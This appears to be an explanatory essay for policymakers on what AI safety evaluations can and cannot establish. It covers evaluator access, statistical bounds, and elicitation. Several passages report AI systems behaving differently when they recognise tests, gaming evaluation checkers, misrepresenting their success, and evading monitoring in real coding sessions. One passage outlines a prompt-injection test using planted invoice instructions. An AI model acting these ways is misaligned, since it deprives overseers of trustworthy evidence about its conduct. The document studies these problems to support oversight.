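# Separating answerable evaluation questions from judgment calls in AI safety advice to policymakers

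## What policymakers are told about AI risk, and on what basis

An AI safety assessment is a written account of what an AI system can do, what harm might result and how well the system's safeguards hold up. Ministers, regulators and legislators rely on these assessments, or on an adviser's summary of them, when they decide whether to permit, buy or restrict a system. The assessments combine test results, expert estimates of what those results mean outside the laboratory, and views about how much risk is worth running. How much risk to run is a choice that belongs to the decision-maker, meaning whoever must answer for the decision. All three kinds of material tend to be presented in the same tone, sometimes in the same sentence, so the reader cannot easily tell what somebody observed from what somebody inferred or preferred.

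### Who writes the assessments and who reads them

The companies that build AI systems know things about them that nobody else does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Developers keep much of this to themselves, but in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

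Some governments have their own testing bodies. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post the institute published before the name change, describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced ("frontier") systems are. The institute sorted its work by depth, from light automated testing, which took one to two weeks including the write-up, to assessments in which outside experts attacked the system by hand, which could take several weeks. It also considered the science "too nascent" for anyone to certify a system as safe, a caveat that is easily lost before a result reaches a minister.

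Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models they did not build. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three kinds of outside help: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field.

Company executives are among the readers because they decide whether to release models. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The test results did not determine that decision, which the companies made while the question was still open.

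*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) lists procurement guidelines and public policy debate among the uses of evaluation results. California has built a law around such evidence. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. The federal scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still not published it when CBS News reported on it the following month (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

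### How much now rests on evaluators

During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked real business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. The heads of the leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers quickly moved in the same direction. In September, California's governor signed one law setting standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators and another creating a registry of them. The governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

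In November, METR published an outside assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its own models. The assessment led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The same NPR story is mostly about what evaluators are not allowed to see. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outsiders would get "employee-like access". Two months later, the company announced a programme that takes in staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors", on narrower terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive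 conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which cuts them off at a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed this to companies granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Johnson that she had heard much the same from evaluators, and wondered what they leave unsaid to keep their contracts.

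Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, which is a reason to discount these complaints a little. But the limits affect how to read an assessment, because if an evaluator could not examine something and does not say so, the reader will probably assume it is fine. More than 200 researchers and evaluators, by Johnson's count, have signed a letter that tries to address this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what kind of access they had. The signatories also want companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

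### The basic terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a recorded result. Testers may, for example, ask a chatbot a list of questions and grade the answers, let an agent act on its own in a simulated office, or give the same task to two groups of people, one with the AI system and one without, and compare how well they do.

A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every system, so that people can compare one model with another or with last year's. In an explainer for policymakers, CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, compares a benchmark to a student's exam. The comparison also covers the weaknesses of benchmarks, since a student can score highly without understanding the subject, teachers can teach to the test, and the questions can leak.

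A capability is what an AI system can do under given conditions, while a tendency (researchers usually write "propensity") is what it is inclined to do when it has several options. For example, an agent with access to a bank's software may be able to send money to an account that nobody has approved. For someone considering using the agent, whether it ever would is the more pressing question. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) divides all empirical assessment of AI into assessments of capabilities and of tendencies, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that the field has focused mostly on capabilities. Tendencies have become hard to test because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave differently then.

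In technical usage, risk usually combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, which someone must set in advance, at which some action is required, such as adding safeguards or halting the release. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul set themselves the goal of defining the point at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds that does so.

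In a risk report, a developer or an assessor states how large it thinks certain risks are, and why. These reports combine test results, estimates and thresholds, so they are where readers most need to tell the three apart, as the risk reports of 2026 illustrate.

### Five sentences for a minister

Suppose that a minister must decide whether an AI agent may run a government payments system. The agent would check claims, release money and chase errors with little human involvement. The minister has ten minutes and a memo of five sentences:

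1. In 300 test runs the agent took no unauthorised action.
2. The agent does not take unauthorised actions.
3. The risk of serious harm from deploying it is low.
4. This will hold for the next version.
5. The risk is acceptable and deployment should go ahead.

The memo is fictional, but nothing about its style is unusual. Read quickly, it looks like five findings. Only the sentence about the 300 runs is one. It has a number in it, it concerns something that happened, and anyone with the logs could check it. (It could still be wrong. Perhaps the logging failed, or the testers had a narrow idea of what counts as unauthorised.)

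After that, the memo's author goes further at every step without saying so. "Does not take unauthorised actions" covers every payment the agent will ever handle, including unusual ones the testers never thought of. "Low" has no figure or comparison attached, and it depends on the size of the harm, which nobody measured in any of the runs. The next version of the agent may not exist yet, and nobody has tested it. No number of runs can establish what is "acceptable", because that depends on how many late pensions the minister should tolerate in exchange for faster processing.

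The steps are easy to miss because the sentences are all written the same way, as short, flat statements without "we think" or "we would prefer". Each also seems to follow from the one before it ("*This* will hold"), so a reader who has rightly accepted the count has no obvious place to stop agreeing.

Inferences like those in the memo do go wrong in practice, though the agent may well be harmless and the deployment wise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. An official who inferred from those scores that the adjusted models were reliable would have been wrong. In the same survey, Bengio and colleagues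 warn that failing to find dangers in testing does not show that the danger is low, particularly if the testers had little access or little time.

In practice, the minister doesn't know what to ask, or whom. The testers can address doubts about the 300 runs, since they can produce the logs. Doubts about "low" are for whoever did the reasoning. For "acceptable", the useful question is who decided that, and on what authority. An adviser or the vendor may have settled it while drafting.

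### Two opposite errors

Such a memo can mislead by presenting a choice as a finding, typically in the form "The evaluation shows that the agent is safe to deploy." No evaluation shows that, because "safe to deploy" means that the remaining risk is small enough, and someone has to decide how small is enough. The wording gives the adviser influence over the decision and lets the minister blame the tests if things go badly, but it leaves no one accountable for accepting the risk. This gap already exists for AI developers. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating the decisions developers make, before a release, about how much risk to accept.

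The opposite error is to call a testable question a matter of opinion. Suppose an official in the minister's department worries about fraud, because a supplier could hide an instruction such as "pay this twice" in the text of an invoice and the agent might follow it. A small team could test this by planting such instructions in a few hundred dummy invoices and counting how often the agent follows them. If a colleague calls it a judgment call before anyone has run the test, on the grounds that experts disagree about AI, the department saves the expense, but the minister has to guess about something the test could have informed.

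Even a frightening and much-disputed question may be partly testable. One example is whether chatbots help would-be attackers plan a biological attack. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran an experiment on this question. According to CSET's summary of their 2024 results, participants' own expertise was more likely to affect the success of their planning than access to a language model. The experiment used models that are now old and covered only planning an attack, not carrying it out, but testers can study the same question with newer models.

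AI evaluations still leave out many things that could be measured. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses to prompts vary.

A department can make both errors in turn. Suppose the minister approves the agent because "the tests showed it was safe", and it then misdirects a month of payments. Many people in the department would conclude that AI testing is just somebody's opinion, and the next time an official proposed a test that plants instructions in dummy invoices, nobody would see the point of paying for it.

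## Questions of measurement, questions of estimate and questions of value

The colleague who dismissed the dummy-invoice test said the matter was a judgment call. People use that phrase for two different things, and the minister's memo is hard to read partly because it contains both.

### Two senses of "judgment call"

In September 1962, the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which the historian Sherman Kent chaired, argued that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Reconnaissance aircraft then found the missiles. The editor's introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of Kent's essays, describes the episode as one of the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence estimates.

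President Kennedy then had to decide how much risk of war to run to get the missiles out. That was also a judgment call, but aerial photographs could not have settled it.

Kent's board had made an analytic judgment, which is a conclusion that somebody infers from evidence, analysis and assumptions. It can turn out true or false. Kennedy had to make a value choice, a decision about what matters, how much, and who bears the cost. Critics may call a value choice reckless, or unfair, or inconsistent with what the same person chose last year, and they may have a good case, but no observation makes it true or false. (Philosophers dispute whether moral claims can be true in some other way. An official sorting through advice can leave that dispute alone.)

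Experts deserve more deference on questions of estimate than on questions of value. A tester who has spent years watching AI agents fail will probably estimate better than the minister how often one will misdirect a payment, but that experience doesn't give the tester any more right to decide how many late pensions are tolerable.

### Three kinds of question and three tests

A question of measurement is one that a feasible test can settle, within a stated margin and under stated conditions, before the decision is due. A question of estimate has a true answer, but the available tests give only partial evidence of it, so an expert has to infer the rest by analytic judgment. A question of value stays open even when everybody agrees on all the facts and probabilities, so somebody accountable has to make a choice.

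Three tests, taken in order, are usually enough to tell which kind of question is on the table:

1. The observation test: is there an observation that would settle it?
2. The deadline test: can anyone make that observation before the decision?
3. The agreement test: would two people who agree on every fact and every probability still disagree?

A question is one of measurement if somebody can make the observation in time, and one of estimate if the observation is possible but will come too late.

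A question that fails the observation test may still be one of estimate rather than value. Suppose an adviser says there is a 3% chance that the payments agent will make a very large mistaken payment this year. By the end of the year everyone will know whether it did, but nobody will have observed the 3%. Two officials who agree on every probability have nothing left to argue about here, so the 3% is an estimate. The agreement test is needed to separate claims like this from value choices. It is also worth running on sentences that have already passed the other two tests, since a single sentence can contain both a finding and a preference.

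People almost never agree on every fact, so the agreement test has to be hypothetical. An official can ask two colleagues who disagree, "Suppose we knew that the agent would misdirect exactly 40 payments a year. Would you approve it?" If one says yes and the other no, further testing will not settle their disagreement. If both say yes, they were arguing about the number, and a test might help.

The order matters because disagreement is easy to notice. Someone who starts from it will tend to mistake testable questions for questions of value, as the colleague did with the dummy invoices.

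### Facts, secrets, mysteries and mice

Intelligence analysts and scientists who advise governments made similar distinctions long before anyone tested a chatbot. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which is mostly about attaching odds to words such as "probable", begins with an officer briefing colleagues on a reconnaissance flight. The officer made three statements about a country that Kent called the Blanks. The first was that there is a new airfield at a particular spot, and that its longest runway is 10,000 feet. The second was that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third was that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways, and that it is possible they will.

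The runway's length is about as close to indisputable fact as intelligence gets, since the camera recorded it. The officer could know whether the airfield is military, but does not quite know it. All the aircraft on the ground are military and the buildings look right, which Kent reckons makes it about 90 percent likely. It may be that nobody alive can know whether the Blanks will extend the runways, because the Blanks may not have decided.

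Kent distinguished estimates that better evidence could help settle, such as the purpose of the airfield, from estimates about decisions nobody has taken yet, which no photograph can show. He also thought that the most important passages in intelligence writing contain far more estimates than facts, because the other side best guards what one most wants to know. All three statements concern matters of fact, though, not what to do about the airfield.

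In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, explained the difference between secrets and mysteries to a commission on intelligence reform. A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. No spy can steal the answer to a mystery, such as Nye's example of whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year, because the people being spied on don't know it either.

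Nye concluded that several groups of analysts should work on mysteries separately. Nye estimated that in perhaps eight cases out of ten, State Department analysts were more optimistic, Defense Department analysts more pessimistic, and the CIA in between. Diplomats look for signs of hope and generals have to plan for the worst, and analysts pick up the habits of the people they serve without anyone corrupting them. Nye also described a way to keep policy decisions out of analysts' hands. When Nye was a Pentagon official, the policy staff proposed a policy and asked analysts whether it would lead to disaster, rather than asking them what the policy should be.

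Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, distinguished puzzles from mysteries in *Risks and Riddles*, an article in Smithsonian magazine. Puzzles have answers, even if nobody has found them yet. The answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can only frame it, by identifying the factors that matter and how they have interacted before. Some of those factors lie with the person asking. For example, the hijackers of September 2001 chose their plan because they had found gaps in American aviation defences, so the threat to the United States depended partly on its own defences.

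Treverton's main example of mistaking a mystery for a puzzle is Iraq. American intelligence treated whether Saddam Hussein had nuclear or chemical weapons as a puzzle, and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that treating it as a mystery might have led analysts to consider whether Saddam feared local enemies more than the United States and was boasting to impress them. The example doesn't quite fit the definition of a mystery, since Iraq either had the weapons or did not. But it does show that answering a question of fact can require evidence about someone's motives, which a technical search will miss.

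In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that some questions of fact can be stated in scientific language but science cannot answer them. He called these questions trans-scientific, and his leading example was the effect of low doses of radiation.

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, which is 1/200 as much, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. That dose was close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had accepted for part of the public, so it mattered whether the increase was real. Testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

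The numbers are so large because a tiny increase is hard to tell from chance. The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 30 times smaller takes about 900 times as many animals. Weinberg's other figure, about 10 million mice for a dose some 30 times higher, is consistent with this.

The probability of a very rare event is no easier to measure. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a reactor's parts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that estimate directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even that would produce only one accident on average. Nor can anyone prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

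Weinberg also stretched the term to cover the behaviour of particular individuals, which varies too much for social science to predict, and priorities among fields of research. Those priorities are matters of value, so they do not fit the definition of trans-science as questions of fact. A letter to the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. An official who hears only that a question is "trans-scientific" cannot tell whether to commission a bigger study, wait for a better method or put it to a vote.

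Weinberg distinguished these kinds of question when discussing supersonic airliners. The link between stronger sunlight and skin cancer was a scientific matter, on which experts agreed. The effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific. Whether to build the aircraft was a political question. Weinberg also gave scientists a duty to say where the science ends, and this duty applies directly to AI advice. Weinberg complained that neither side in the public dispute over low-level radiation was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable.

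These schemes do not fit each other's examples. The mouse question is not a secret, because nobody is hiding the answer, and it is not a mystery in Treverton's sense, because the answer does not depend on future events. A scientist could easily have measured the SS-20 warhead, but the analyst lacked access to it. Together, the older distinctions give three reasons why a question of fact may remain an estimate, and each has its own remedy.

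| Obstacle | Examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the answer and keeps it private | The SS-20's warhead; a developer's unpublished test results | Access |
| Nothing has settled the answer yet | Whether the Blanks will extend the runways; how criminals will use a model not yet on sale | Waiting, or planning for several outcomes |
| The test would be too large, slow or harmful | Half a per cent more mutations in mice | Indirect evidence, or a cheaper method |

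None of the remedies in the table would help with a question of value.

### Sorting the minister's memo

"In 300 test runs the agent took no unauthorised action" answers a question of measurement, since the testers have already made the observation.

As written, the claim "The agent does not take unauthorised actions" is an estimate. It fails the observation test because no number of authorised payments could prove it, although a single unauthorised one would refute it. Weinberg similarly argued that no finite experiment can show that a pollutant is totally harmless. The claim would answer a question of measurement if the author restated it as a rate, with a margin of error, for payments like those in the test.

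"The risk of serious harm from deploying it is low" is also an estimate, but "low" is often used to mean "low enough". Under the agreement test, if two officials have the same figure and still disagree about whether it is low, one of them is using the word to approve of the risk.

The claim "This will hold for the next version" fails the deadline test today. Like the briefing officer's statement about longer runways, it may depend on things that even the developer has not yet decided. It is a strange estimate to rely on, because the minister can avoid needing it by approving only the present version and asking for new tests when the next one arrives.

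Whether the risk is acceptable and whether deployment should go ahead are two questions of value. Someone could accept the risk and still oppose deployment because the money would do more good elsewhere, as Weinberg noted about the supersonic airliner.

### "Is this model dangerous?"

Officials ask how much risk a model poses more than they ask anything else, and the question doesn't yet belong to measurement, estimate or value alone. Developers mostly approach it by testing capabilities, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these tests do not directly measure risk.

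The agreement test can mistake a difference in how people use a word for a difference in values, so advisers have to define their terms before applying it. Suppose two advisers read the same report on a model that is good at finding flaws in software. They agree on every fact and probability, but only one calls the model dangerous. By the agreement test, they must differover values. They may, but it is also possible that one uses "dangerous" to mean "could contribute to serious harm in the wrong hands" and the other uses it to mean "makes serious harm more likely than the tools criminals already have".

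With a definition in place, the question splits into three parts. If the task is safe to set, a trial can measure how much more often novices succeed at it with the model than without it. The number of people who would seriously try such a thing, and the number who would get past the safeguards, have to be estimated. Whether the model's benefits justify the resulting harm is a value choice.

Choosing a definition also involves some value judgment. If the standard is "worse than what criminals already have", a series of models can each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. Some philosophers conclude that values enter all analysis, but even if they are right, the adviser can still record which definition the assessment used and who chose it.

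### "Would it behave the same if it knew it was not being tested?"

This question sounds like a mystery, or even a matter for philosophers of mind. It is a question of fact with a fairly clear observation attached. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity at issue without reference to what the model "knows". Take some behaviour, such as covertly breaking rules. Let $P_T$ be its rate in contexts that look like tests and $P_D$ its rate in contexts that look like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

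$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

An average score cannot reveal the differential between how often a model shows a behaviour in tests and how often it does so in ordinary use, however many runs are averaged. The proof compares two imaginary models. One shows the behaviour every time in tests and never in ordinary use, and the other shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two contexts, both models score one half, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

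The gap between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use can reverse a conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, which is above the limit.

The question therefore passes the observation test, at least where the behaviour has a counterpart in real use; some scenarios exist only as tests, which leaves nothing to compare them with. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026) reported that AI coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. Because ordinary use begins after release, figures like these come too late for whoever decides whether to release a model, but in time for a department deciding whether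 to renew a contract, so the same question can be one of estimate for one decision-maker and one of measurement for another.

Before release, an expert has to infer the gap between a model's behavior in evaluations and in real use, and the evidence on the gap's direction is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the score substantially.

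A small experiment on Anthropic's models got the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative. The result is also compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added line hinted at what the test was about as well as announcing it.

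To correct a model's test results, an adviser needs an estimate of how far, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. A count of how often the model recognised the test does not provide this. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high for such awareness. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect on behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

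### A new method, and tests nobody should run

OpenAI has been trying to address part of this problem before the deadline. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and replays them with the new model to see how it behaves. Because the conversations came from real users, the new model should be less likely to treat them as a test.

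A record of how far off such predictions have been could turn this estimate into a measurement. OpenAI checked predictions of this kind using public data. Researchers took roughly 100,000 conversations from a public collection called WildChat, had five models write new final replies, graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and compared the rates with the best available figures from actual use. A developer that knows its usual error can attach a margin of error to its next prediction. The margin holds only while people use the new model much as they used the old one, and OpenAI warns that older conversations may miss failures that turn up in current use.

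Researchers have no ethical way to observe directly whether a model would help a novice carry out a biological attack from start to finish, because they would have to arrange an attempt. They can study the planning stage, or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and use the results to estimate whether the model would help in a real attack. This remains a question of estimate, however precise the results on the substitute tasks may be.

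Estimates of this sort depend heavily on the assumption that connects the substitute to the real case. Weinberg's estimate of half a per cent assumed that harm is proportional to dose. His footnote mentions indirect evidence that at low doses harm rises with the square of the dose instead. If that held up to 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by one part in 40,000, which is 200 times less. The experiments at high doses would be equally sound either way. Proportionality is a linchpin assumption, an unproved supposition on which the conclusion depends. An adviser who reports the half a per cent without it leaves out the part most likely to be wrong.

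Decision-makers sometimes insist on an estimate that analysts cannot make. Kent describes officials telling analysts that if they refused, the officials would take the question to people who knew less. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It labelled such work "intelligence assumptions for planning" rather than "estimates". It also printed in red across the tables that nobody should use them without the cautionary text, in case the two were separated.

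Limits on time and money are easier to change than the harm a test would cause. When an adviser says that a test is not feasible, this often means that it would take longer than the department has allowed, for example four months instead of six weeks. The minister can change both the budget and the deadline. Whether better information is worth the delay is a question of value, and the adviser should state it openly rather than write only that the test was "not possible in the time available".

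### Which boundaries move

The boundary between measurement and estimate moves in both directions as science improves. Replaying real conversations may make some questions testable, while models that recognise tests are making others harder to test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. An official could once have read a score as a fair sample of a model's behaviour, but may now need an expert to interpret it, so a label of "measured" should carry a date and the name of the model. Better instruments do little when the answer depends on a decision that nobody has made yet, and the answer remains an estimate until somebody makes it.

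The boundary between questions of fact and questions of value does not move in this way. Americans had argued over how much radiation a nuclear plant should be allowed to give its neighbours, until engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the old limit or less, which was so little that hardly anyone still wanted to fight about it. Weinberg wrote that this had moved the question of the permissible dose towards science, but the engineers had not discovered how much radiation is acceptable, and somebody still had to decide that a hundredth was good enough and worth the price. The minister could similarly require a person to approve any payment above a few hundred pounds. The minister would still have to choose how much risk to accept, but much less would depend on that choice.

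## What an evaluation can settle

How far the minister can rely on the memo's 300 clean test runs depends on simple arithmetic and on several facts about the test that the memo leaves out.

### Successes, failures and effort

If an AI system completes a task in a test, it can do that task. If it fails, the testers know only that it failed with their tools and instructions, and somebody else may later get the same system to succeed.

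*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper one. Its best example is a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Taking the first score as the model's limit would have understated its ability by a factor of 20.

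Elicitation is the work of getting a system's best performance out of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff do this for one set of software tests. They first try the model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Then they run each main task six times and check whether the model had a large enough text budget. Carelessness at any of these steps lowers the score. The choice of tools alone may matter a great deal. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 to tools of this kind, more than to better models.

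The number of attempts matters too. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. A test that allows only one attempt therefore understates the chance that a criminal who can keep retrying will succeed.

When testers fail to find a dangerous use for a model, their failure is still evidence, but its strength depends on who they were. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle settle whether criminals can misuse a current model, provided the testers are better than the criminals at finding dangerous uses. Testers may have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If a strong team with that version finds nothing in several weeks, an amateur will probably find nothing either. The same result is much weaker evidence about a hostile state, and it is of very little help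 to the minister in predicting what people could do with the same model using next year's tools. A memo that reports a failure therefore needs to describe the testers' skill, their access to the model and the time they spent.

A recorded success can also be false. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, for example by satisfying the automatic checker without doing the task. METR searches its runs for this kind of cheating, first with software and then by hand, and rescores the runs where it finds any. Without such a check, a success rate may be too high to serve even as a lower bound.

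### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose that the payments agent takes an unauthorised action in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that fits comfortably with a clean record, set that chance at 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

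The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, which means that if the true rate were higher, all 300 runs would be clean less than one time in twenty.

If the department puts 10,000 payments a month through the agent, a rate of 1% means 100 unauthorised actions a month. Their cost would have to be estimated separately. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. An agent that takes an unauthorised action once in 1,000 payments, or ten times a month, would complete 300 runs without one about three times out of four.

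One failure in the 300 would have raised the upper bound only to about 1.6%. "No unauthorised actions" and "one unauthorised action" are therefore statistically close, though they look very different to a reader.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean runs needed | Unauthorised actions it allows, at 10,000 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 a month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 a month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 a month |
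| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 in about eight years |

Three million runs equals the number of payments the department makes in 25 years. A simulation that takes little compute could complete them much faster, but not if a person has to check each run, and the developer may well replace the model before the testers finish.

This calculation assumes that the 300 runs are independent, and often they aren't. Testers may write 50 dummy invoices and run each one six times, and the repeats may add little evidence. In METR's tests on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the payments agent were completely consistent on each invoice, the 300 runs would provide only as much evidence as 50, the upper bound would be about 6%,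 and the department could see 600 unauthorised actions a month.

Most cases fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. If the outcomes of two runs on the same invoice have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ runs on it carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, six runs are worth about 1.7. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of METR's software tests, call the usual assumption of independence "certainly wrong" and include a correlation of this sort in their own model.

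Dependence also affects what happens after deployment. One model handles every payment, so misreading a new invoice format could cause a hundred errors in an afternoon, even if the yearly average stays within the bound.

The bound also covers only claims like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real claims involve a supplier who has just changed bank details, and nobody thought to include such a claim. The 300 clean runs give no information about these claims, and the agent could get them all wrong, making 200 errors a month. Fraudsters make this worse because they look for an invoice that works and send it again, so their invoices aren't a random sample.

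### What the score is a score of

A test may measure something other than what its name suggests. For its influential "time horizon" measurement, METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at tasks that take a person two hours, and it may finish them in minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI agent can work without help, although the name suggests it does.

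In METR's original method, the chance $P$ that a model completes a task depends on the time $t$ that a person needs for it:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, the value of $t$ at which $P$ is one half. The formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount, $\beta$.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption against 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The assumption holds fairly well for most task lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model that advances from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that advances from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold on the chart. They also point out that the human time for 29% of the tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid timings of people doing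 those tasks.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An adviser can therefore put more weight on the pace of improvement than on any one model's horizon.

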